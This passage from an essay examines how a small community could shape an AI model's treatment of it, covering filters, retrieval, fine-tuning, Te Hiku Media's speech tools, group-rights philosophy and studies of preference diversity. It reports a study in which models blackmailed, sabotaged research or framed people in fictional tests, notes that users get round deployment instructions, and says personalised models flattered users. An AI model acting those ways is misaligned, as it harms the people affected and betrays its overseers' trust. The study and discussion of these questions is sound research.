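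Imitations also tend to be inaccurate. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) asked four language models to answer questions as members of various groups and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. The models often sounded more like outsiders imagining the group than like its members, and their answers varied less than real people's. An assistant that learned about the community mostly from the 60 million tokens written by outsiders could easily make the same mistakes.

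The quickest remedy is a *deployment instruction*, text that the company places before every conversation. The company can add or delete it in minutes, which suits a council that may change its mind. But a determined user may bypass it, for instance by describing an elder without naming the community. The instruction also covers only the company's own product, since other businesses that build on the model write their own instructions.

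Requests like this have worked for individuals. In October 2025, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video generator, Sora, after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. King is one identifiable person with an estate that can speak for him, but a request about elders in general needs a definition of who counts as an elder.

**The Sora 2 requests.** On 27 October, four weeks after OpenAI launched Sora 2, the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA, 2025) wrote to OpenAI to object on behalf of 36 companies, including Studio Ghibli and Square Enix, according to GamesRadar's *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco, and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI*. CODA, which works against piracy of Japanese films, games and music, had found that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content, and concluded that OpenAI had trained on that content.

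CODA asked OpenAI not to train on its members' content without permission, and to respond sincerely to members' complaints about infringing outputs. It also rejected the opt-out that OpenAI reportedly offered, because Japanese law generally requires permission in advance.

CODA was right to separate training from outputs, since OpenAI could stop training on the members' films and still generate their characters from fans' drawings. But CODA's second request is weak because OpenAI could answer every letter sincerely without changing any videos. A list of characters to block, with a deadline, would have been easier to act on.

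Such a list works for a character that a studio owns, but not for a general resemblance to Japanese animation. A filter that blocked the whole style would also stop independent artists who draw that way. The archive community has the same problem if it objects to the rhythm of an elder's speech, because a novelist from the community may want help writing dialogue with that rhythm. The community should instead ask the company to stop attributing words to elders.

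### Withholding restricted stories

The keepers could help the company recognise restricted stories by supplying titles, characters' names and a short description of the events that must stay private, but not the full texts. The company also needs to know which topics remain open, or its model may refuse to discuss the ceremony at all.

An *output filter* checks a draft answer before the user sees it. A filter that only matches exact wording would miss retellings. A second AI model can check for a story's events instead, but it will make mistakes. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions about the community, 200 of them seeking a restricted story. If the filter blocks 99 per cent of the answers that would tell a story and 2 per cent of the rest, it stops 198 stories and 1,996 harmless answers. About nine in ten refusals would then go to people who asked for nothing restricted.

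The company can reduce these mistakes by checking for particular events rather than for any mention of the ceremony. It can also replace the refusal with a sentence explaining that the community restricts the story and naming whom to ask. The student would then learn about the restriction, and a member entitled to hear the story would know where to go.

The archive could serve those members itself through *retrieval*, in which an assistant fetches text while it is answering:

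1. A member logs in to the assistant with an account that the association issued.
2. The assistant sends her question to the association's server.
3. The server checks what she may hear, and perhaps the season.
4. It returns the permitted passages, and the assistant answers from them.

The association can close an account or the whole server at any time. However, it can't recall a passage that the company has already stored, so its agreement should forbid the company to keep passages or train on them. The company also doesn't need to know why the server refused someone, since the reason may be private. If the server returns nothing, the assistant may draw on a missionary's memoir from its training data, so the filter has to stay on for anyone without permission.

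A future model might keep restricted knowledge in separate modules. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method for confining *dual-use knowledge*, which people can use for good or harm, to modules that someone can switch on or off. A developer could try this with restricted stories, but would have to plan for it before pre-training. The developer would also control whether the modules are on, whereas the association controls its own server.

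### Speaking about the community

The community has a good claim to accuracy, but not to a veto over how the model behaves toward it. A request to describe the community positively would make the assistant less honest, and no engineer could tell when the assistant had met it. The council can instead send a list of errors with corrections and evidence, say which name the community uses for itself, and ask that the assistant include the community's own account.

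Retrieval suits this well because the association can correct its page without waiting for anyone to retrain a model. If the student asks why the community left a valley in 1890, the assistant could fetch the archive's explanation and present it beside a historian's, attributing each. The association shouldn't control the whole list of sources, since the council might leave out a scandal. If the association closes the server, its account disappears from the answers and the student sees only what outsiders say.

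A company can't write a correction for every possible question. To change how the assistant generally discusses the community, the company has to train the model.

### Training on a group's preferences

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to base a model's rules on public opinion (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the rules that had broad agreement into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. They then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well at language and maths, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including disability.

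So ordinary people can write rules that work in training. But in a country the size of the United States, only about one in 17 random samples of 1,000 people would include anyone from a community of 20,000, and a rule that mattered only to that community would probably fail a requirement for broad agreement. The community would do better to run the exercise among its own members.

The company may not learn what members want by having them rank a model's answers, either. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. If both answers read like a tourist brochure, an elder can pick the better one but can't say that she wanted something else. Zhang and colleagues found that generating more varied answers helped models learn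 how people's preferences differ, and then collected almost 200,000 comparisons. A small community could also have its members write or correct answers themselves.

For *community-specific fine-tuning*, the company would train the assistant further on a few thousand such answers. It can store the result as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights loaded on top of the original model. If the community withdraws permission, the company can delete the adapter and return to the original model. Withdrawal is much harder if the company has already merged the adapter into the main weights or published it.

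**How far training carries over.** Fine-tuning on examples can fix the examples and little else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional tests in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often it misbehaved:

| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
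|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same approach with more scenarios | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

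The advice conversations looked least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet they worked as well as a set of material 28 times as large that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

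In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the material wasn't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

None of these tests concerned a community, so applying them to elders takes some guesswork. They suggest that 10,000 examples of the assistant refusing to say "I am an elder" might not stop it from writing a political speech in an elder's name. The company should also train the assistant on conversations that explain why the imitation is wrong, for example because listeners may follow advice that no elder gave. It should teach the community's history through documents rather than chats, because Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned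 facts better from documents. They also suspect that training on chats full of new facts can lead an assistant to make things up.

They also found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. Asking the assistant to speak as an elder also gives it another identity, so the effect of training tied to its usual character may weaken when the community needs it. That is a good reason to keep the instruction and the filter even after fine-tuning.

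### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

An assistant that works badly in a language can do more damage than one that doesn't work in it at all. Pine and two language organisations report that US federal services sent out emergency information in garbled Alaska Native languages, apparently after machine translation, and that people have sold AI-generated vocabulary books full of false words under the names of invented authors. In a language with few fluent speakers, learners may have nobody to correct such mistakes. Companies make this worse when they demonstrate a tool in English and let a community assume that it works as well in the community's own language.

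The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media faced a harder choice because Whisper, the speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, worked well. Only 1,381 of the 680,000 hours of web audio in its training data, or 0.2 per cent, were in te reo Māori. Four members of Te Hiku objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), asking who had given the developers "the right to create a derived work from that data" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

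According to Best of AI's summary, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Te Hiku also tested Whisper by fine-tuning it on recordings that Te Hiku manages under its guardianship licence. The fine-tuned model made significantly fewer mistakes, added punctuation and followed speakers' exact words more closely. Te Hiku still said it would not deploy such a model, because of how Whisper's developers had obtained their data and the harm that outsiders' tools could do to Indigenous languages.

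Fine-tuning would have settled a complaint about accuracy, but not Te Hiku's objection to the model's origins and to outsiders deciding what happens to the language. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, thought generative AI could help revive Indigenous languages, but he told Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, that "it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment.

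In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell asked for the Māori language to be removed from OpenAI's Whisper models. The user proposed working with Māori on how to use their data, then retraining the models without it. Another user replied that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the models, and suggested blocking the language instead. Whisper predicts the language of a recording before transcribing it, so anyone running it can block Māori by setting that language's probability to zero.

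The block suppresses Māori in Whisper without removing it, and everyone who has downloaded the model would have to add the block separately. Whisper would then probably transcribe Māori speech as if it were another language, which wouldn't help people who need captions. Te Hiku had not asked for the block either. Mahelona joined the discussion to say that they wanted to know what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it.

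Te Hiku built its own speech recognition instead. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) recounts that in 2013 elders in the Far North had resolved to nurture the region's language and use new technology to help it survive. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that when Te Hiku later asked the public for recordings, 2,500 people signed up and gave over 300 hours of speech in ten days.

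The first model learned from about 400 hours of speech and a later one from about 5,000. The later design has 120 million weights, compared with 1,550 million in the largest versions of Whisper, and it handles both Māori and New Zealand English. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that its *word error rate*, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, fell from 27 to 10 per cent.

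Te Hiku measured this on its own test because FLEURS, a widely used one, was poor. The Māori recordings in FLEURS had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language badly, and its translator had used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. Te Hiku's test includes native speakers born before 1930, whose speech the community most wants to preserve. As the model got better at understanding these speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. A company judging progress by FLEURS alone might have discarded the version the community preferred.

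Te Hiku once held back a new model even though it had a better error rate. Many people in the Far North pronounce "wh" as "h", saying "hakarongo" for *whakarongo*, "listen". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua*, "forward", into "haka mua", which makes no sense. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write "h" whenever it heard an "h" sound. The model also confused two grammatical words, but the sentences still made sense, so the team would have released it if that had been its only fault.

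They refused to release the model with the first fault, because that fault misrepresented the people the model was for. They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The two or three language specialists on the team could stop a release even when the model's scores had improved. An outside company can copy that arrangement by agreeing in advance which mistakes will block a release and who decides whether one has occurred.

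The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) reports that the Māori transcription tool Te Hiku launched in 2024 is 92 per cent accurate. By late 2025 Te Hiku had developed a synthetic voice and was building its Papa Reo platform so that smaller language communities could make their own tools and keep their data. Jones envisaged a network of Indigenous-owned computing centres to run these tools.

### Running a model or working with a company

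A community can now build some speech tools with very little data. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic voice that the researchers Keegan and Eng made from less than eight hours of good recordings. Its word error rate was 6.78 per cent. The voice can run on a local machine without the internet, so whoever owns the machine can switch it off. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* reports that the voice has a Waikato-Maniapoto accent and that Keegan hopes other *iwi* (tribes) will use it as a template for their own dialects.

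Recognising speech is often harder. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on three languages of Vanuatu. After training on half an hour of speech in one of them, the model still got about 42 per cent of the words wrong. A general assistant needs far more text than most small communities have, and a community that runs its own model has to pay for computing and staff. The community also has no control over the bigger assistant its children use at school.

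A partnership can change how that assistant behaves. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Google has worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori language commission, to make Google Maps pronounce Māori place names more accurately. The request was narrow and easy to test, and the commission is a public body with a mandate for the language. But Google runs the product, so the commission should get a written commitment if it wants a say over later changes.

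Permission can depend on results. A media release on RNZ lists conditions for using archive recordings with Te Hiku's tools, including a review of whether the tools have improved at handling dialects and names that people no longer use. The archive association could similarly license its verb tables for a year and renew the licence only if the lessons improve.

### Judging members

For systems that score job applications or assess tenants, a practical request is that the company submit pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of community membership, such as a surname, a village or a way of speaking, and change the system if the results differ.

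A company that only looks for insults can miss this problem. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty for these speakers in 27.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.8 per cent for speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive but left these judgements in place. Companies have since replaced those models, but a polite assistant could still judge people unfairly.

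An output filter can't catch this discrimination, because a rejection letter to one applicant can look reasonable. The company that trained the model can retrain it, and the employer can stop using the score or have a person decide. The council has no permission to revoke, because no permission could make discrimination acceptable.

### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | Who holds the switch | How the community can change its mind | Common failure |
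|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The developer | Ask for a revision, then wait for retraining | Too general to cover one community |
| Deployment instruction | Whoever runs the product | Ask for new wording, which takes minutes | Users get round it, and other products lack it |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the product | Send a new list of what to block | Refuses harmless questions or misses retellings |
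| Community-specific fine-tuning | Whoever holds the weights | Have the adapter deleted | Works only on cases like the examples, or teaches a stereotype |
| Retrieval from a community store | The community | Close the server | The assistant falls back on outsiders' accounts |
| Community-run model | The community | Switch it off | Costs a lot and reaches few people |

Most of these instruments require information from the community. The filter needs a description of each restricted story, and comparing job applications requires knowledge of how members speak. Te Hiku could fix its model's spelling of Far North speech only because people had given it recordings with regional variation. A community that withholds everything will often get worse treatment from the assistant, but handing over the data can repeat the loss of control that the community objects to.

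The community can reduce this conflict by giving a company only what a particular change requires. Testing usually takes much less data than training, and the community can run a test without giving the company the test itself. Te Hiku doesn't publish its benchmark, to protect the community's sovereignty over its language. The archive's teachers could likewise ask the assistant 500 private questions and send the company only the scores and a few examples of mistakes. The company would have less to learn from, but it couldn't train on the test.

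### A conduct request for the archive

The council, the keepers and the association could send one letter, with each signing only for matters within its authority. Disagreements among members need separate arrangements.

1. Do not write or speak in the first person as an elder of our community, living or dead. You may quote published interviews, write obvious parody and help families write about their relatives. Please add an instruction today and include the reasons in the training of your next model. (Council)
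2. Do not retell or summarise the stories on the keepers' list, wherever you learned them. Use the list only for filtering, and delete it when the keepers ask. Tell users that the community restricts the story, and keep answering other questions about our ceremonies. (Keepers)
3. When users ask about our history, fetch the public account from our server and present it beside other sources, saying whose each one is. Correct the errors on the attached list within 30 days. We are not asking you to remove criticism of the council. (Council and association)
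4. Keep teaching the everyday language. Before each new version, let our teachers test it, and pause the lessons if it fails on any of the mistakes we have agreed are serious. If the assistant doesn't know a word, it should say so. (Association)
5. Do not let anyone's membership of our community lower their score for a job, a home or a service. No permission from us changes this. (Council)
6. Ask us again before you add a cloned voice, publish the weights or use our material for a new purpose. Our permissions last 12 months, and we may end any of them sooner by writing to the person you name as our contact. (All three)

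The fourth request lets the member abroad continue her lessons, and the third gives the student an account that the community helped to write. The council could send the first three requests and the fifth to the rival company almost unchanged, because none of them depends on whether a company trained on the archive.

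## Handling members and users who want something else

If the company agrees to everything in the community's letter, its assistant will follow the same rules for every user, including people who had no part in making them. Four of those people might object, even if the right bodies made each decision properly.

- A playwright in the community voted against the ban on imitating elders, because his plays are full of elders talking.
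- The member abroad wants to continue her language lessons, but a newly elected council thinks people should learn the language only from other people and has asked the company to end them.
- The student wants to know, for an essay, why the community left a valley in 1890.
- A historian is writing a critical book about how past councils punished families who broke the community's customs.

The playwright can't demand that every rule have his agreement before it binds him, since no group could then decide anything. He can fairly ask for a real vote, a rule that goes no further than its purpose requires, and a chance to change it later. The member abroad has a stronger claim because the language is as much hers as the council's, and she may have had no vote. The student is entitled to an accurate answer without explaining why they want it. The historian can expect the assistant to discuss this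 council as frankly as it would any other government. But none of the four has a right to everything the model could produce.

### External protections and internal restrictions

The playwright and the member abroad belong to what philosophers call an *internal minority*, the members of a group who disagree with its collective decision or are made worse off by it. Will Kymlicka, a leading liberal defender of group rights, distinguishes two kinds of claim a group can make. An *external protection* shields the group from the decisions of the larger society, such as when a state reserves land for an Indigenous people. An *internal restriction* limits members' freedom to question or change the group's own customs. Kymlicka defends external protections that make groups more equal, but generally rejects internal restrictions.

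A rule about an assistant can both protect a community from outsiders and restrict its own members. A rule against imitating an elder protects the community when an advertising agency asks, but restricts a member when a playwright from the community asks. The company can't separate the two cases unless it knows who is asking. Kymlicka's distinction between external protections and internal restrictions is still useful for finding requests that the community should drop because they only restrict its own members, such as a request that the assistant not tell people how to marry outside the community.

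Chandran Kukathas takes a different view, which Okin (1998) describes and criticises in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*. He thinks that minority groups have no claim to special support, but that the larger society should leave them alone, even when they treat their members illiberally, as long as members are prepared to go along with the group's way of life and are free to leave. On this view, the community could run its own assistant under any rules it liked. But a council that wants a general assistant to enforce its customs is asking for more than to be left alone.

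Okin objects that members may go along with a custom because they have no realistic alternative. Kukathas himself warns that a group's elite and its ordinary members can have different interests, and Okin uses this warning to criticize his standard. The people who lose most from a custom are often women and girls, and much of the loss happens at home, where outsiders don't look. Upbringing can also rule out other ways of life. She describes Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel that taught boys almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic, which left a boy with no gift for religious study badly prepared for anything else. Okin later wrote an article about whether members can realistically leave their groups, *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002).

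Her argument gives the company a reason to ask who would lose from a rule before adopting it. But a company that copied a people's archive is badly placed to reform that people's customs. It can decline to enforce a custom against members without taking a position on how the community should live.

### Leaving a rule that applies to everyone

Someone who leaves a church no longer has to follow its rules, but the playwright could move to a city and give up his membership, and the assistant would still refuse to imitate an elder for him. He can also avoid the rule without leaving the community, by switching to the rival's assistant or running a model on his own computer.

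Whether he can really switch depends on what else is available. Switching may be easy for a playwright with a laptop, but not for a child whose school provides only one assistant, or for the member abroad if no other model works well in her language. If the community persuades every developer to adopt its rule, nobody can avoid it by switching, so the more widely companies adopt a rule, the narrower it should be.

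Less is at stake here than in most of the philosophers' examples. The playwright can still write an elder's speech himself under the rule, so he loses only a tool's help. The member abroad, however, may lose the only conversation she has in her language.

Members who can't easily opt out of a rule need a say in it. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper about AI and the Hakka language, recommends checking who in a community holds the right to decide and what opportunities less represented speakers have. When speakers disagree about which form of the language is authentic, the paper recommends recording the disagreement rather than treating it as a labelling problem to eliminate. The assistant could likewise teach the words of two villages and say which village each word comes from. The community's permissions also expire after 12 months, so the playwright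 can raise his argument again every year.

### Sandra Lovelace and the Tobique Reserve

Sandra Lovelace's human rights case concerned how far a membership rule may cut someone off from her own culture. Lovelace was born a Maliseet Indian and grew up on the Tobique Reserve in Canada. When she married a non-Indian man in 1970, she lost her legal status as an Indian under the Indian Act, and with it her right to live on the reserve. An Indian man who married a non-Indian woman kept his status. After Lovelace's marriage ended, she wanted to move back to the reserve.

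The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty called the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sided with Lovelace in *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981). Article 27 of the Covenant protects the right of people in ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture and use their language with other members of their group. The Committee later stressed in a general comment that this right belongs to individuals.

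The Committee decided for itself whether she belonged to the minority. According to the human rights network ESCR-Net, it counted her as a member because she had grown up on the reserve and left only for the years of her marriage. Keeping her off the reserve interfered with her right because no community elsewhere shared its language and culture. The Committee found that excluding her was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the group's identity. Canada changed the law in 1985.

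The Canadian Parliament wrote this rule, not the Maliseet, so the case doesn't settle what a people may decide for itself. Canada did argue, though, that it should change the Act only after consulting Indians, who disagreed about equal rights for women. In *Kitok v Sweden* (1988), a Sami man had lost his membership of a reindeer-herding community under a Swedish law that limited the number of herders. The Committee accepted that restriction because it protected the welfare of the Sami minority as a whole and he was still allowed to herd reindeer, though he had no legal right to.

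The Covenant binds states, not companies, but the two cases suggest asking whether the restriction preserves something the community would otherwise lose. Pasture runs out if too many herds graze on it, and a secret stops being one when enough people know it, but a language doesn't run out when another person learns it. The keepers can therefore justify restricting a story more easily than the council can justify ending the lessons.

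### All of Us and the tribal nations

The closest precedent comes from medical research. All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), collects health data and samples and aims to include at least a million people. Anyone in the country who meets its criteria can join, so the programme had to decide what to do when citizens of a tribal nation wanted to take part but their nation had not agreed.

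*A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* reports that one programme's partners began recruiting in areas with large Native populations without first consulting tribal governments. The programme then hastily formed a tribal advisory committee.

The All of Us Research Program's *2023 Tribal Consultation Report* (2023) describes how the programme consulted tribes and handled Native participants' data. Formal consultation began in 2019. The programme opened its research platform in May 2020 but left out the data of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. In March 2021 it promised not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's permission, and not to tell researchers which tribe a participant belonged to unless that tribe agreed. It also told Native participants that they could withdraw between March and September 2021, before researchers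 received any of their data.

The programme planned to add the data of those who stayed, but in 2022 two tribal advisory committees urged it to wait until it had a better review process. It consulted again in 2023, but no elected tribal leader attended the main session that September, and it received only two letters afterwards, one from a tribal leader and one from an inter-tribal organisation. The programme added Native members to its oversight boards and drafted a policy that forbids researchers to work out participants' identities or tribes. It then planned to release the data in late 2024.

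Researchers can now use these data, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Working with All of Us data*. People who live on tribal land can join online or at a centre elsewhere, but the programme has not yet partnered with any tribal nation.

In effect, the programme lets each person decide whether to take part, and each nation decide whether anyone may recruit on its land or use its name. An AI company could similarly let the playwright contribute recordings of himself, but market the result as the community's voice only if the council agreed.

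The United South and Eastern Tribes Sovereignty Protection Fund (USET SPF, 2023), which represents 33 tribal nations, told the NIH that an option to withdraw was "not sufficient". It wanted the NIH to require Native participants to opt in again to stay, and to require their communities' consent as well. The NIH had rejected a new opt-in as too great a burden on individuals. USET SPF answered that putting individual concerns first leaves communities at risk. It added that tribal nations include all their citizens, wherever they live, so the NIH still needs to ask the nations when it recruits outside tribal land. The National Indian Health Board (NIHB) also called for each nation's consent before the programme collected data from its members.

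Not every nation objected to the programme. In its 2023 letter, one tribe called it a unique opportunity for tribal citizens to help shape precision medicine. More than two thirds of the 4.1 million people who identify as Native live in urban areas, so a tribal veto would bind many people who live far from the government using it.

The critics have the better argument about silence, because someone who missed the notices in 2021 stayed in the programme, which is weak evidence that they wanted to. A new opt-in would have fixed this without giving anyone a veto over another person's choice. Requiring the nation's consent for each participant is harder to defend, because a government could then keep a sick citizen out of research she wanted to join. But hiding the tribes' names only partly protects them, since a damaging claim about Native Americans in general affects every nation.

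### How much members of a group disagree

One rule for a whole group is easier to defend if most members want the same thing, but researchers find that people disagree a great deal about what they like in a chatbot's answers.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Participants saw up to four models' answers to their opening question, and even the model that Americans chose most often won only 45 per cent of the time. The researchers then simulated letting 100 people choose a single model for everyone. If all 100 were white Americans, average satisfaction in the US was slightly higher than with a representative 100, but it was lower among people who weren't white. A council that surveyed only members at home could similarly adopt a rule that pleases the average member but leaves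 those abroad worse off.

People within the same country also disagree. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, 15,000 participants each saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The answers varied on scales such as traditional to secular, and every country had substantial numbers of people at both ends of each scale. The team's Community Alignment dataset now holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

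Age may divide people's preferences about AI models more than ethnicity or politics does. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. If that holds in a small community, a council of elders may be a poor guide to what the community's teenagers want from an assistant.

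Outsiders may not notice these differences. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave 200 people in five countries situations in which a local custom conflicted with someone's personal preference. Participants said what they would do themselves and what society would consider appropriate. They agreed least about situations in their own country. The company's staff may therefore think the community is more united than it is, and a model would be a poor way to check. The best of the six models tested had a correlation of only 0.24 with people's uncertainty about these situations.

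Giving each member a personal model might seem to solve the problem. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by inviting 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Share of opening answers people liked best |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
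| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Model given a written description of the individual | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on many different people's preferences. Adapting the model to the individual added little, so a community could do quite well by training one model on the preferences of a wide range of members. However, both trained models flattered people more than the other models did, and participants rewarded them for it.

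Most of these studies measure which chatbot answers people prefer, and none focused on sacred stories. Community members who disagree about an assistant's tone might still agree almost unanimously that it shouldn't reveal a ceremony. The evidence supports having few collective rules and using them where one person's choice takes something away from everyone else, while users can decide matters of taste for themselves.

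### Defaults, notices and logins

A company can carry out a community's wishes in ways that leave users more or less freedom. Four designs are worth comparing.

| Design | What the user meets | Does it need to know who is asking? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default with an override | The community's preference, unless the user asks for something else | No | The people the community wants to stop can override it too |
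| Notice | A full answer, with a sentence about what the community has asked for | No | It prevents nothing |
| The community's own service | Extra material after a login | Yes | It can create a record of who asked for what |
| Limits only on imitation and disclosure | A refusal of those two things, and ordinary answers to everything else | No | It treats members like strangers |

A default that users can override suits choices that mainly affect them. Some autistic people prefer the term "autistic people", while others prefer "people with autism". An association could ask an assistant to use the first term by default, but the assistant should switch when a user describes herself with the second. Similarly, a language learner could choose a different village's dialect from the default.

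A notice suits cases where the community has a view but no right to veto. For example, the assistant could tell an unrestricted story in July and mention that the community tells it only in winter. A member would learn about the custom without having to follow it. Notices should be short and rare, or people will stop reading them. The company shouldn't attach one to every answer about the council, since that would give the council the last word on its own conduct.

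Neither design protects a secret or prevents an imitation, because the damage happens as soon as one user gets the answer. To prevent that damage, the company needs a refusal that users can't override, and a login for members who may hear the restricted stories. The company can combine all four designs, but only the login requires it to identify anyone.

### Checking who is a member

To find out who belongs to a community, a company has to collect data about ethnic origin, family and often religion. Someone hostile to the community could use a list of users allowed to hear a certain ceremony to identify believers.

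If the company instead guessed from people's names or the way they write, it would still hold a record of their supposed ethnicity, and it would misjudge some members, such as people who married in. An assistant might also treat a member who says she belongs differently from one whose surname suggests it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) signalled to models in several ways that a user was Black or White. When the kind of signal was the same, such as a name, the models' answers shifted in almost the same way for both groups, with a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was only about 0.66 when different kinds of signal indicated the same group.

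People also prefer to be asked. On average, participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74.2 out of 100 when it used what people deliberately tell a system, and at 52.5 when it inferred things about them.

An assistant could even be stricter with someone if it knows she is a member. The models that Borah and colleagues tested were less willing to let people depart from their own country's customs than to let foreigners do so. An assistant might similarly tell the playwright to respect his elders' wishes when it would simply have helped an outsider.

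All of Us avoids some of these risks by not checking whether participants are enrolled in a tribe and by forbidding researchers to infer enrollment from where they live. The association in the archive example has to check membership, because it needs to know who may hear a restricted story. It could do the check itself and give each member a pass that shows the company only which stories the account may open. The company would still learn that the account belongs to a member, and the association would see the questions that reach its server. In a community of 20,000, a few questions about a burial might identify someone. The association should therefore delete questions once it has answered them, and nobody should need a pass for language lessons, history or criticism.

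### Settling the four cases

The assistant should refuse to write a speech for the playwright in the name of a real elder, or one that readers could mistake for a real elder's words, as it would for anyone else. It should help him with invented elders in a play, because the audience knows that it is watching fiction. The council's request mentions elders "of our community, living or dead", so it does not rule out invented ones. But this exception is also the easiest way to get around the rule. A mining company could ask for a play in which an elder praises its new mine, then cut out the speech and publish it. The assistant can refuse when a fictional elder takes sides in a current dispute. Some misuse will still get through, but the exception is worth keeping because without it the rule would deny the community's own writers help that every other writer can get.

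The company should continue the everyday language lessons despite the new council's objection. It should tell learners that the council would prefer them to learn from people, and tell them where they can find a class. The association can still withdraw its own verb tables and recordings, which would make the lessons worse. The company should pause the lessons if the teachers find serious mistakes. If the community offers good lessons of its own to members abroad, the case for overruling the council becomes much weaker.

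The strongest objection to this settlement is that learners change a language. If a few thousand people learn from the assistant, its mistakes could spread among 20,000 speakers who have no way to undo them, so the member abroad is choosing for them too. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) reports on Indigenous speakers in Mexico who insist that communities decide whether their languages enter AI at all. One of them, the Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, also holds that all languages have an equal right to be used in every sphere. Many speakers probably hold both views. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025), a nationwide survey, found that speakers prioritised translation and finding information but worried about privacy and the use of public data to train AI. The council should win if it can show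 that the lessons are damaging the language or drawing learners away from its speakers. Without such evidence, the company shouldn't take away what may be the member's only way to practise.

The student should get the kind of answer the community's letter asks for, without having to log in or explain why they are asking. One such answer harms nobody, but thousands of them, drawn mostly from outsiders' writing, could shape what the community's own children believe about their past. This is a serious objection to careless answers, but refusing to answer would only send the student to the outsiders' books. The community can respond with corrections and its own account.

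The assistant should discuss the councils' punishments with the historian as freely as it would discuss any other government's. The company shouldn't send the historian's questions to the association's server, because that might reveal to the council's allies who is asking. The assistant should still withhold restricted stories, and tell the historian it is doing so. But the keepers decide which stories are on the restricted list, and they could use it to hide evidence of what past leaders did to other people. If the historian suspects this, a reviewer accepted by both the keepers and the company could read the disputed entry in confidence, and have it removed from the list if it conceals wrongdoing rather than protecting a ceremony.

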